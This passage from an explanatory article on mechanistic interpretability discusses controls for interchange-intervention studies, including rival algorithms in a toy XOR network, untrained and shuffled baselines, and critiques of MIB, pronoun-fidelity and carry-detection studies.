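The same calculation works with 19 shuffled variables in place of 19 untrained copies, and is then a permutation test in the strict sense. A low p-value against untrained copies means that training changed the score, while a low p-value against shuffled variables means that the map did more than memorise types. A parasite feature could produce low p-values in both tests.

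### One network, two algorithms

A network can also match two algorithms even when the map has no flexibility. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour at the same level of simplification but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Its search of the small XOR network found both kinds of incompatibility.

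This can happen in an invented network of the same size, which has two hidden layers, takes two bits $a$ and $b$, and outputs 1 when they differ. The first hidden layer has three units, which detect "only $a$", "only $b$" and "both". In the second, one unit adds these three to get "at least one", and another copies "both". The network outputs 1 when "at least one" minus "both" is above 0.5.

| Input $(a, b)$ | Only $a$ | Only $b$ | Both | At least one | Output |
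|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One algorithm stores "only $a$" and "only $b$" and outputs 1 if either holds. Swapping the values of those two first-layer units between inputs always gives the algorithm's output. The "both" unit is included in the sum and then subtracted, so it cancels, and the output depends only on "only $a$" plus "only $b$". For example, with base input 11 and "only $a$" taken from input 10, the sum is 2 and the difference is 1, so the network outputs 1, as the algorithm does.

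The other algorithm stores "at least one" and "both" and answers 1 if the first holds without the second. Swapping the values of those two second-layer units between inputs always gives the output this algorithm predicts, because the difference between the units exceeds 0.5 only when their values are 1 and 0. Both algorithms have an IIA of 1.00 on single neurons with the identity map.

Both descriptions can reasonably be called true here, at different depths. But a researcher who had tested only one would have reported it as the algorithm that the network implements. Testing untrained copies of the network would not have revealed the problem. The identity map has no parameters to train, so the copies could all score at chance while both algorithms scored 1.00 on the trained network.

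Muratore and Mathis (2026) observe in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) uses only the algorithm's output after the swap and ignores its variables and mechanism. Two algorithms that predict the same output for every swap therefore always get the same IIA. Algorithms that predict different outputs can also both pass, because each is tested with its own swaps and its own block.

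The control is to fit a map for at least one rival algorithm that also solves the task, with the same budget, and to report both scores. If both pass, the result should be reported as the set of algorithms that pass. Dropping the swaps on which a preferred algorithm fails would make this ambiguity worse, because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, removing questions can only increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly. A rival's failure is weak evidence against it unless the map could have expressed that rival, as the RevNets' failure on the first object's identity showed.

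The control's main weakness is that someone has to think of the rival algorithm. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, there is no systematic method for choosing candidate algorithms, and earlier work proposed a few by hand.

### What recent studies report

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which proposed the carry hypothesis, compares methods for finding a variable inside a model. One of its baselines, Full Vector, replaces the entire hidden vector with the source's. It needs no training, so no flexible map can inflate its score, and it shows whether the chosen site carries the information at all. But it also swaps everything else at the site. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, a full swap would tend to produce 29, while swapping only the carry should produce 81. A trained block can therefore beat Full Vector on this task whether it has found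 the carry or a parasite feature.

The carry task shows why benchmark scores should be reported with controls. The map in *Parasite Features* would have counted as an improvement on rotations if judged by accuracy alone. Sutter and colleagues identified the false match by plotting how points in the map's plane changed the answer, and they supported this diagnosis by deleting the plane.

Muratore and Mathis use MIB to test a method that needs no executable algorithm. The researcher lists the answers that a variable can produce and states which of them a swap should yield, and the method learns a small linear subspace in which swaps yield those answers. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps because, citing the theorem about unrestricted maps, they argue that a successful alignment is weaker evidence when the map is non-linear. They compare their method with supervised alignment using the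 same data and training budget, which makes the comparison fair, but both methods could have found the same false match.

Their training targets come from the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, so a high score does not imply that the model can do the task, and accuracy should be reported separately. They also report that when the investigator chose the answer on held-out requests, a subspace trained for both purposes produced it 94.8 per cent of the time. This is good evidence of control, but a parasite feature can also provide control.

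The answer-list format would make the unrelated-variable control unusually easy to run. For the carry, the list contains the sum with a carry and the sum without one, which differ by 10. A researcher could train a second subspace using a list whose sums differ by 3. If it worked as well as the first, the first subspace's success would not be evidence that the model uses the carry to set the tens digit.

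*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* has a good control in its comparison of rival mechanisms, but it lacks other controls. A model reads, for instance, that a technician is "they" and a customer is "she", and then has to choose a pronoun for the technician. It might retrieve the pronoun bound to the technician, repeat the latest pronoun, or follow the stereotype for the occupation. Boundless DAS, applied across the layers of six models, found all three mechanisms in every model, with best IIAs between 0.60 and 1.00. The study concludes that all three subspaces exist. But a map that is too flexible would also succeed for every hypothesis, and the main-text sections on training and validating the maps report no untrained copy or shuffled variable that could distinguish the two cases.

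The study controls for rival algorithms with a transfer test. It built three datasets, each designed to isolate one mechanism, froze the trained rotations and scored every rotation on every dataset. In Gemma-2-9B, the rotation for the latest pronoun scored 0.99 on its own dataset and at most 0.12 on the other two, which is strong evidence that it is specific. The rotation for stereotypes scored 0.70 on the dataset for bound pronouns, where the rotation for bound pronouns scored only 0.51. The study concludes that these two rotations behave as one overlapping subspace, which is a fair reading but undercuts the introduction's claim of three separable subspaces. The test needs no further training, and any study with several candidate algorithms could use it.

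A negative result needs a different control. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for carries in versions of Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes read the carries from the activations about equally well after supervised fine-tuning and after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Dalton then used Boundless DAS to try to swap the carry between pairs of sums with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that the swap should change a single digit of the answer. A swap counted as a success only if the whole answer was correct. On 64 held-out pairs, the swap succeeded once in the fine-tuned version and eight times in the final one.

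Because the criterion is strict, a swap that merely disturbs the answer doesn't pass. But a low score can also come from searching the wrong layer, a failed search, or a model that does not represent carries in this form, and Dalton acknowledges that the results do not distinguish these explanations. A positive control would help. The researcher runs the same search, with the same budget, for a variable that the model almost certainly uses, as Sutter and colleagues did with whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the search finds that variable but not the carry, the failure is more likely to be specific to the carry.
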